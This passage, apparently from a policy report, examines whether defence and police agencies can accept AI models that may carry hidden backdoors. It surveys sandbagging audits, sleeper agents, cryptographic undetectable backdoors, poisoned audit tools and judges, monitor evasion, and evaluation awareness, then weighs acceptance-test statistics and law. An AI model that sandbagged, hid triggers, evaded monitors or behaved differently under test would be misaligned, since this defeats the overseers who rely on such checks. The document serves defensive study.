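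Training also has to cover the right task. A demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but no demonstration from another task raised Oak's score on them. For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a correct demonstration. Taylor and Bloom add in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that models with passwords may be unrealistically easy to restore, since a model that underperformed in pursuit of a goal might resist the training.

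Later evidence is mixed. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) restored full capability in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by replaying stored activations from a password, without changing the models' weights. The exact password mattered surprisingly little. But *Designing Deceptive Model Organisms that Successfully Evade Auditing* (2026) describes sandbagging models designed to withstand auditing techniques, so the success of fine-tuning on earlier models may be misleading.

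### How far sandbagging resembles a backdoor

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) notes that a password-locked model resembles a backdoored one, in that a cue unknown to the examiner switches its behaviour. But the cue has the opposite effect. Cedar underperformed unless given the password, so the blue team saw the fault in every test and only had to distinguish it from incompetence. A sleeper agent behaves well until it is triggered, so its examiner may never see the fault.

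This difference probably explains why one demonstration was enough for Cedar, while much more training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. The demonstration corrected an answer that Cedar was getting wrong, but training a sleeper agent to write secure code for prompts marked "2023" has nothing to correct, because the model already does so. Oak is more like a sleeper agent, since its fault appeared in only one kind of situation and training on other situations did not change it. The UK result is therefore encouraging for a buyer who fears that a model is hiding an ability, but much less so for one who fears sabotage after an unknown trigger.

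### What cryptography allows a builder to hide

A better examiner might have won the UK game, but theory suggests that some backdoors would defeat any examiner. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about whether the company could keep a secret way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, and whether the bank could find out.

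The first applies to any classifier when the examiner has only black-box access. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can build a backdoored version so that nobody without its secret key can feasibly find any input where the backdoored and clean versions differ. The second applies when the examiner also has the weights and training data, but it covers only certain simple training methods. It assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

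"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let *T* be any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Then the difference

|P(*T* rejects a backdoored model) − P(*T* rejects a clean model)|

is negligible. A test that rejected 90% of the backdoored models would also reject about 90% of the clean ones. In the terms used earlier, this is a limit on screening.

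The white-box result does not carry over directly to language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) works on extending it to image classifiers with many layers. It notes that the original proof needs a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution. The weights of a pre-trained model follow no known formula.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved a stronger result for deep networks that satisfy three conditions, one of which is a fixed random first layer. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly tell backdoored versions of these networks from honest ones, because the honest ones have the same weakness: some very different inputs produce almost the same output. The difference is that the malicious trainer knows how to find those inputs. Other researchers have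 extended undetectable backdoors to language models in theory, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe those constructions as far from practical.

### A game with a random trigger

Even if nobody can tell that a finished model has a backdoor, an operator might still notice when the trigger arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game between an attacker and a defender in the Alignment Research Center paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The model is a function that answers yes or no, and both players know the class *F* of functions it could be. The attacker also knows the defender's method.

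1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of ordinary inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, each with a probability of 50%, and has to say which.

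The defender has a chance because the attacker must commit to *f* before the trigger *x*\* is picked at random. Suppose instead that the attacker could choose both functions after seeing *x*\*, and that every function in *F* answers "yes" to exactly one input. The attacker could make *f* answer "yes" to *x*\* and *f*\* answer "yes" to some other random input. In both cases the defender would receive a function with one random "yes" and an unrelated input that almost certainly gets "no", so the defender could only guess which function it was.

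How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of *F*, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible pattern of yes and no answers is matched by some function in *F*. For example, the class of functions that return "yes" for every number above some cutoff and "no" for the rest has a VC dimension of 1. A single number can get either answer, depending on the cutoff, but with two numbers, no cutoff gives "yes" for the smaller and "no" for the larger.

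If *d* is the VC dimension and the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

In the proof's method, the defender learns a new function from about 1/(5*ε*) random inputs and the model's answers to them, then uses it to predict the answer on the suspect input. A sample this small is unlikely to include an input that the backdoor affects. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and reports a trigger if the vote disagrees with the model's answer. With *d* = 10 and *ε* = 1/100,000, each vote uses about 20,000 inputs and the defender wins at least about 99.8% of the time. With *ε* = 1/100, each vote can use only about 20 inputs, and the proof no longer guarantees that the defender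 does better than guessing.

This method can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also considered defenders who must work efficiently. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in *F* from examples, then an efficient defence exists. But if *F* contains everything that a circuit of reasonable size can compute, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The second result assumes, among other things, that programs can be securely obfuscated, or rewritten so that they do the same thing but nobody can feasibly work out how.

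Some defences are much faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer by following a series of yes/no questions to one of its leaves. If all inputs are equally likely, an input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any particular leaf 20 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the leaves at least that deep together receive at most 0.1% of inputs. A backdoor that affects hardly any inputs needs such a leaf, so the defender only has to count the questions on the suspect input's path. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it examines how the model reached its answer. White-box methods for language models have a similar aim, but the researchers note a lack of other examples of mechanistic defences.

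### What the theorems imply in practice

A clean result from any efficient test does not prove that a model has no backdoor, because backdoors that such a test would miss are possible in theory. The backdoors people actually plant may still be detectable. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but find it plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

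How the backdoor entered the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. These attackers must teach the model the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too. In tests on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, every backdoor that worked for the attacker could be reconstructed.

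This is good news for recovery, but it assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which an examiner usually lacks before deployment. It also does not address how to detect that a backdoor exists. And a supplier who controls the whole model does not need poisoned labels and can instead edit the neurons directly, as in Microsoft's November 2026 experiment. Kaneko's theorem does not cover that case.

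The encouraging result in Christiano and colleagues' theory is equally hard to apply. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters, so for a model with billions of them, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one ordinary input in a billion. A trigger such as a random five-token password could be that rare, but the year 2024 could not. A real saboteur can also choose the trigger, whereas the attacker in the theory's game cannot.

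More information about how the supplier made the model could help. Christiano and colleagues observe that in their hardest case, a defender who had a secret used in building the function could easily recognise the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest that the supplier could prove it had carried out an agreed training procedure correctly. Producing this proof would take the supplier considerably more work than training alone, and it helps only if the buyer knows what procedure to ask for.

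Theory also offers a parallel to the UK finding about removal. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The simplest illustration is a task whose true answer is a linear function, so that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for any *r*. Instead of giving the model the suspect input *x*, the defender picks *r* at random and asks about *x* + *r* and *r*. Each question looks random on its own, so a rare trigger in *x* is unlikely to reach the model. The method depends on the structure of the correct answers, and a task such as writing secure code has no comparable formula.

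### Compromised audit tools

An examiner's own tools may also be unsafe. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed that an SAE can carry a backdoor that takes effect when someone runs an unchanged language model with the SAE inserted.

Many of the audits described earlier also used one language model to judge another. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang et al., 2025) studied an adversary who controls both the model under evaluation and the judge. Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data tripled the score the adversary's model received. With 10% poisoned, judges that screen for toxic content passed toxic prompts as harmless 89% of the time. Merging the judge with other models reduced the attack's success to nearly zero while keeping the judge accurate.

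An examiner therefore should not accept an SAE, a probe or a judge from the supplier without testing it separately. Training the tools independently is safer, but it costs more, and training an SAE requires access to the suspect model's activations. Independent training would not protect against a poisoned public dataset, so Tong and colleagues' merging remedy may be useful even for tools made in-house.

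### Secret tests, costly evasion and combined evidence

Defenders can reply that an adversary may not know which test they will face, that evading it may make the model worse, and that several tests together may be harder to pass than one.

The UK game gives some evidence that keeping detection methods secret helps, though it was not enough on its own. The red team could train its models against the black-box methods it expected, and those methods failed badly. It could not train against probes, which produced the best evidence of the first phase, but it still disrupted them by guessing.

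Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, designed a test that uses secrecy more directly. A consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer and asks a company to train an image classifier on the authority's data. The authority trains its own pool of fewer than 30 clean and deliberately poisoned models by the same recipe. It then scores the company's model *θ* by its typical distance from the clean ones, *θ*ᵢ:

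*s*(*θ*) = median of *d*(*θ*, *θ*ᵢ)

The authority sets a threshold using its own pool, and a score above that threshold indicates a backdoor. The method often separated clean and poisoned models completely, and the team also tested it against a company that adapted to avoid detection. However, the authority has to know the full training recipe and be able to afford to repeat it. Nobody could do this for a large language model, though a buyer might for a small fine-tuning job.

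Misleading an adversary may work better than withholding information. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) analyses attackers who combine different skills in a prompt to get past a model's defences. If the defender gives the attacker false information about the model's weaknesses, the attacker loses the advantage of having many combinations to choose from. This is a mathematical result about prompts, and nobody has shown that it applies to backdoors.

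A secret test also has to differ substantially from published ones, because a supplier can try every published method on its own model before delivery. An examiner who keeps only the threshold or the choice of layer secret may gain little. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in models that reason step by step, warns that many probing-based defences detect traces of known attacks and that adaptive adversaries may evade them.

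The evidence that evading detection reduces capability is weaker. The UK red team found it hard to fine-tune models without damaging their performance as agents. Baobab and Maple each lost about ten points on the hacking challenges, so the team had to leave those results out of the game. But both models were benign, so fine-tuning in general caused the damage, and a more careful supplier might avoid it. Minder and colleagues' experiments offer a little more support, because mixing in ordinary text to hide the traces of fine-tuning sometimes made the model learn the planted facts less well. Even if evasion did reduce capability, a buyer could notice only if they knew how well the model should perform.

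*Neural Chameleons* (December 2025) reports that developers can train a model to evade activation monitors, including monitors that weren't used in training, with negligible loss of capability.

The remaining option is to combine tests. If two tests each miss 20% of bad models and their errors are independent, rejecting any model that fails either test misses only 4% of bad models. If each test also flags 5% of clean models, the combined false-positive rate rises to almost 10%. But an adversary will try to build a model that passes both tests, and if the tests always miss the same bad models, the second test catches nothing extra.

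A combination of tests should be harder to defeat if the tests examine different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) provides evidence for this from jailbreaks, where combining a probe on the model's activations with a separate classifier improved robustness more than combining two separate classifiers did. The researchers used the test data to choose each detector's weight, so the measured benefit may be somewhat too high. The attackers were also writing prompts for a model they had not built, whereas a supplier who controls the activations has more ways to interfere with a probe.

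The examiner also needs a way to weigh results that disagree. In the first phase, the UK blue team had evidence from transcripts, prompts and probes, and let the two weaker kinds outweigh the strongest. Setting the weights in advance would prevent this only if the examiner based them on sufficiently difficult models. Reading transcripts had exposed a sandbagging model in the trial round, so weights based on that round would probably have favoured transcript reading, which later failed on Cedar.

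## Could a defence or police agency accept a model on these tests?

An agency that finds a working trigger has good reason to reject the model. Finding none is a much weaker reason to accept it, and on the published evidence it would not be enough by itself. Most experiments so far have tested whether a method can work at all, but an acceptance test has to support a decision to use a particular model for a particular job, which an official may later have to defend to a minister or a court.

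### What an acceptance test must deliver

Before the test begins, the buyer should write down which results lead to rejection, who decides borderline cases, and what further evidence can overturn a bad score. In the UK sandbagging game, the blue team let weaker evidence outweigh its probes. An agency under pressure to deploy has another reason to set the threshold early, because it will be tempted to move it after seeing the score.

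A threshold is of little use unless the buyer knows how often the test passes a backdoored model and how often it rejects a clean one. These rates can change with details the buyer never sees. In TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, every backdoor worked on more than 95% of triggered prompts. Reese and colleagues report that detectors with perfect scores in that round gave widely varying results on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, the same change lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than five percentage points.

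A less reliable backdoor may still be good enough for an attacker. If the trigger works 30% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 97%.

TrojAI's testers found a similar dependence when they fitted linear probes to 40 language models using the known triggers. The probes' average AUROC at the best layer was 99.8% when the planted reply had come straight after the trigger in training, but 86.5% when it could come anywhere after the trigger. A buyer cannot tell from the finished model which figure applies.

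The test also has to cover the threats that worry the buyer. A search for fixed phrases does not cover a secret loyalty, and a scan for poisoned examples does not cover a backdoor made by editing neurons. The buyer could list each kind of backdoor it fears beside the test that addresses it, or write "none" if no test does. Many agencies would write "none" often. Reese and colleagues list agents, advanced reasoning models and models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas their programme did not cover, and those are the systems agencies are now buying.

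Every update produces new weights, which the earlier pass does not cover. The buyer can use the comparison methods described earlier to see what changed from the version that passed. But if that version already had a backdoor, the subtraction will cancel it, so the buyer still has to repeat the full test from time to time. An agent given a new tool or data source also needs a new test, even with the same weights, because it may now read text in which a trigger could appear.

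Missing one backdoor matters more than missing one disloyal employee because every copy of a model is identical. If an agency hires 1,000 people and 1% of them secretly work for someone else, it has about ten traitors. If it deploys 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the expected number of compromised copies is also ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000, and if it is 1,000, one message could trigger them all.

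Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the Pentagon planned to give millions of service members, employees and contractors access to GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool. In May 2026 it also announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks. Using several suppliers would limit the damage from one backdoor if their models do not share a base model or poisoned data.

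### Three illustrative calculations

The inputs to these calculations are invented for illustration, apart from the arithmetic of time and vocabulary size.

First, suppose an agency gives a model *n* test tasks, drawn at random from the work it will do, and sees no defection. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the model passes 30,000 tests without a failure, the agency can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one task in 10,000. At 100,000 tasks a day, the model could still fail almost ten times a day.

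The bound applies only to inputs like those tested, and an attacker decides when the trigger appears. An adversary could withhold the trigger until the first day of a war, then put it in every email the agency receives. The bound would not apply that day, even if it was correct for the test period.

Second, suppose the agency searches by brute force for a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. At a million tests a second, a year of testing covers about 3 × 10¹³ of the 10²⁵ possibilities, or roughly one in 300 billion. In many of the models that Microsoft's scanner examined, part of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. If three particular tokens in the right order are enough, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities and a year covers about 3%. The agency would probably still fail, and it would learn nothing about triggers that are not phrases.

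The third calculation concerns how much a pass should reassure the agency. Let *q* be the chance of a backdoor before the audit, *d* the share of backdoored models that the audit catches, and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule,

P(backdoor | pass) = *q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]

The table uses *q* = 1% and *f* = 20%. It shows what would happen to 10,000 models if the audit catches 90% of backdoors, and if an adversary who prepares for the audit cuts that to 25%.

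| | Audit catches 90% | Audit catches 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models that pass | 10 | 75 |
| Backdoored models that fail | 90 | 25 |
| Clean models that pass | 7,920 | 7,920 |
| Clean models that fail | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Chance of a backdoor after a pass | 0.13% | 0.94% |
| Chance of a backdoor after a fail | 4.3% | 1.2% |

If the adversary prepared for the audit, a pass lowers the risk of a hidden trigger only from 1% to 0.94%. The agency can't tell from the pass rate whether the adversary prepared, because about 80% of all models pass either way.

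Whether a 0.13% chance of a backdoor is low enough depends on how much harm the backdoor could do. Suppose the agency would lose 200 times as much from a backdoored model as it would gain from a clean one. Accepting a model is then worthwhile only if the chance of a backdoor is below one in 201, or about 0.5%. Only a pass from the stronger audit brings the risk under that limit. An audit must catch about 60% of backdoors to meet the limit, so the decision depends on whether the audit would still catch that many if the backdoors were built by someone who expected it.

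To be 95% confident that a test detects more than 60% of backdoored models, the agency would have to try it on at least six and catch them all. To be equally confident that the test falsely flags fewer than 20% of clean models, it would need at least 14 clean models and no false alarms. All 20 models would have to resemble the one under review, and skilled opponents would have to build the backdoored ones. The UK game had two sandbagging models, and the blue team caught one of them in each phase. That is too little data to distinguish a 60% detection rate from a 25% one.

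False alarms are also a problem. Even with the stronger audit, about 96% of the models that fail are clean, so a fail should usually start an investigation. If the audit's errors are independent, a supplier that releases a clean update every month has only a 7% chance of passing all 12 audits in a year. Repeating the audit may not improve detection much, because an audit that misses a backdoor one month may well miss it the next.

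### What the buyer needs to see

Most of the white-box methods require the weights. A supplier could run the tests itself and send the buyer the results, but the buyer would then be relying on the organisation it is supposed to be checking. Comparison methods also require a clean reference model that the suspected saboteur did not control.

Access to the training data would help the buyer a great deal, since data screening gave Lamerton and Roger's auditors a lead that their black-box audits did not. If the data is too large or secret to hand over, the buyer can ask for provenance records, though even a signed record cannot prove that the supplier told the truth. These records identify the base model and the datasets, describe each stage of training, and list the people who could change the weights.

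The auditors should not depend on the supplier for their pay or for permission to publish unwelcome results. They also need tools that the supplier did not build, for the reasons given in the previous section. For a classified system, they need security clearances as well, so fewer people can do the work.

How much of this a buyer can get depends on the kind of model.

| What the buyer needs | Vendor's closed model | Open-weight model |
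|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only if the contract grants access | Yes |
| Clean reference | Perhaps an earlier version from the same vendor | The public original, if the buyer trusts its developer |
| Training data | Only if the contract grants access | Usually not |
| Control over updates | Often with the vendor | With the buyer |
| Someone to hold responsible | The vendor | Often nobody |

Installing a closed model on a government network does not necessarily solve the access problem, because the contract may still forbid the government from inspecting the weights. Open weights solve that problem. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes fully open-source models, whose developers also release the code and training data, from models that are only open-weight. A buyer of an only open-weight model can run every probe described so far but cannot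 screen the training data.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly investigated Chinese open-weight models. In their November 2026 report, the committees' chairmen warn that American companies are coming to depend on these models as telephone carriers once depended on Huawei equipment. One of the report's five main findings is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, but the five do not include a finding that a Chinese model contains a planted backdoor.

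The report does cite evidence that should worry a buyer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The sleeper agents behaved in much the same way when a prompt gave the year as 2024. But ordinary training could have produced the Chinese models' behaviour without anyone intending it, as with TrojAI's natural trojans. A buyer of a coding agent might reject the model either way, while an intelligence agency would want to know whether the behaviour was intended.

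The same account gives an example of how a buyer can lose track of a model's origin. Anysphere, an American company, built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only when an independent developer identified the base. Comparing Anysphere's model with Moonshot's could reveal what Anysphere had added, but not anything Moonshot had planted, because that would be in both. A police force that buys a finished product may be two or three companies away from whoever trained the original model. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) covers research by Cisco, a networking company, showing that country-of-origin labels can hide what a model was built from and the behaviour it inherited.

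Knowing the original developer is not enough either, because other people can modify open weights cheaply. Bot Mutiny reports that it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of a model by the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A buyer should therefore check that its copy matches the developer's release.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend a provenance standard, an AI "bill of materials" and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban can work only if buyers know where their models come from, so it depends on the provenance standard and the bill of materials. A ban would not protect an agency from a disloyal employee at an American supplier.

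A model that fails a test after deployment can be slow to replace. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch models almost at once for most other uses. An agency that expects to repeat its tests should have a replacement ready, or it may find reasons to keep a model that has failed.

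### What officials ask for now

IARPA originally wanted TrojAI to produce software that could quickly, accurately and robustly detect backdoors before a model was deployed. The final report's recommendations are more modest. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to set up a dedicated red team or certification body to test models intended for critical systems. They consider no single safeguard sufficient, so they recommend combining testing with careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filters on the running model, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They also recommend more research, and warn that the owner cannot be certain a model is clean even after someone tries to remove a known backdoor.

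A shared certification body would be especially useful to police forces, few of which could assemble the reference models and specialists that an audit needs. But every force in the country would then rely on the same tests, so a supplier that learned how they work could prepare a model to pass them.

US defence law now requires rules on AI security but does not specify which tests to use. Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI models. The policy must address model tampering and supply-chain attacks and include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The act became law in December 2025 and allowed 180 days for the policy, so it was due in mid-June 2026. Congress also asked for a report by August 31, 2026 on the department's AI security,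 including the risks of using models from foreign countries of concern.

Section 1513 deals with contractors. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), it orders a security framework that covers data poisoning, insider threats and adversarial tampering, then changes to procurement rules that require contractors to comply. The framework protects weights, training data and source code, as well as the software that evaluates whether a model is trustworthy. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems, but the secretary must weigh security against slowing AI development. Neither section names a test for backdoors or gives the department a right to inspect a contractor's weights.

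The department is also trying to buy AI faster. The Department of War (2026), as the US government now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the memo makes being able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases. It also calls for a "wartime approach" to removing "blockers", including those in testing and certification.

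Thirty days may be long enough for an audit. The UK blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, and a larger team could do that in a week. But thirty days is probably too short to also build comparable clean and backdoored models and measure the audit's error rates on them. An agency that wants both speed and known error rates would have to do this work before the release, with the supplier's help.

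Vincent reports that a bill two senators introduced in 2026 would require Pentagon suppliers with AI contracts worth at least $100 million to disclose to the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, any sabotage or unauthorised access, and worrying behaviour such as evading safeguards. They would have to report national security incidents within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities within seven days, and confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. These disclosures could help an agency estimate the chance of a backdoor before an audit, but they would not reveal sabotage that the company had missed or had carried out itself.

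Other requests suggest that officials do not yet have the tests they want. *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) describes a US Army request to industry for ways to protect AI from data poisoning and manipulated inputs. *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the US defence department and the US intelligence director's office want software for running reproducible tests on any vendor's model against criteria the government sets. Such software would help agencies set a decision rule in advance, but it cannot make up for a test that misses backdoors.

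DARPA, the US military's research agency, gives the fullest official account of what is missing. Its *AI Forge*, a June 2026 agenda for university researchers, draws on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The first theme is "operational interpretability", which means methods that people in the field can use to understand and predict what a model will do. The agenda treats this as an unsolved problem because many current methods show only that a feature correlates with a decision. National security users need testable claims about which mechanism caused the decision and how it will behave under stress. Antoun and colleagues' work illustrates the difference, since removing their perfect attention feature had no effect.

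DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the whole internet, so it asks for models that resist poisoning and for tests that detect the effects of a backdoor when nobody can find the poisoned data. It also wants provenance records that let an official establish exactly what is running and what has changed since the last version, using signed files, repeatable training and comparisons of behaviour between versions. Finally, it asks for measures of robustness credible enough to support certification. DARPA lists all of these as research problems, which suggests that it does not yet have a reliable acceptance test.

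No defence or police agency appears to have said publicly that it accepts models based on probes or SAEs. Neither section of the defence act mentions them, and the TrojAI report's chapter on the programme's impact on government does not name an agency that uses the programme's detectors to approve models. An agency could be using such methods in secret.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is more specific about poisoning. It requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police systems have no general exemption, and the high-risk list includes AI that police use to assess the reliability of evidence or to profile people during criminal investigations. A coding agent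 that maintains a police database would probably fall outside the list, even though a backdoor in it could do serious damage.

The Act lets suppliers assess their own compliance for most of the police uses on the list, without an outside examiner. Self-assessment is poor protection if the supplier is the suspected saboteur. Under the 2024 text, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

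### The case for using the tests as one layer

The tests can be worth running even if an agency does not fully trust a pass. If an audit recovers a trigger, the agency can check it directly, so the finding is valuable whatever the audit's error rates. Testing may also deter some attackers. A commercial supplier with a reputation to lose might not risk a 25% chance of exposure, though a hostile state might.

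Good provenance also reduces the risk, because it makes a backdoor less likely before the audit begins. If better records and tighter control of access cut that chance from 1% to 0.1% in the third calculation, a model that passes the audit that catches only 25% of backdoors has about a 0.09% chance of containing one. With the stronger audit but without the better provenance, the chance is 0.13%. The agency may also find it easier to check who had access to the weights than to invent an audit that a capable adversary cannot beat.

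Restricting an agent's permissions reduces the loss if everything else fails. Suppose the agency keeps the agent away from its most sensitive systems, halving the possible loss from 200 times the model's value to 100 times. The highest acceptable risk then rises from about 0.5% to just under 1%. A model that passes the weaker audit, with a remaining risk of 0.94%, is now within the limit, although almost all of the improvement comes from the restriction.

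DARPA's agenda supports the same approach. It proposes that developers of containment systems assume the agent may be untrustworthy and set firm limits on its actions, permissions and access to information. Because checking every action would take too long, it suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring the rest as they happen or afterwards. A probe could help identify which actions need a closer look, and a false alarm would then lead to a few minutes of review rather than rejection of the model.

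Some jobs leave less room to restrict an agent. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Project Griffin, which aims to build agents that read the Army's network sensors and act against intruders automatically. Such an agent needs broad access and cannot wait for a person to approve each step. An Army official warned that vulnerable agents would give adversaries something new to attack. The more an agency needs an agent to act quickly and alone, the more it has to rely on provenance and testing, and the stronger that evidence should be.

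Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several TrojAI teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although performance on the reserve models varied. An adversary who prepares for the whole combination could remove much of this advantage (see the previous section).

### How a pass can do harm

The main argument against using the tests is that officials may treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is. An agency that would have kept an untested agent in a restricted environment might give a tested one access to live systems. Suppose a pass from the weaker audit persuades the agency to lift restrictions that had halved the possible loss. The chance of a backdoor has fallen only from 1% to 0.94%, but the loss from one has doubled, so the agency is worse off than if it had never run the audit.

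This is a plausible mistake, because the person who grants permissions is rarely the person who ran the tests. The test report may describe the methods, their error rates and the kinds of backdoor they cannot find, but the person granting permissions may see only the word "passed". A police force choosing from a catalogue of approved products may never see the report. DARPA raises a related concern that automated interpretability could produce fluent explanations that do not reflect what the model is doing, leading people to trust it too much.

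Behavioural tests can also give false reassurance when a model recognises that it is being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models adjusted their behaviour when they detected a test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of evaluation awareness. These results do not show that anyone planted a backdoor in the models.

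An agency could reject every model because no test can prove that one is clean. But it would lose the work those models could have done, and people and conventional software can also be compromised. It could instead deploy models without white-box tests and rely on provenance, restrictions and monitoring. That would avoid false confidence in an audit, but the agency could miss a crude backdoor that a few days' work could expose.

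An agency can reduce the danger by recording a pass narrowly. It could approve one set of weights for one job, with a fixed list of permissions and an expiry date, and state on the approval which kinds of backdoor the tests did not cover. It could also require a decision separate from the test result before anyone widened the permissions. These measures would not make the tests more accurate, but they would let the agency act on a trigger it found without taking a greater risk whenever it failed to find one.
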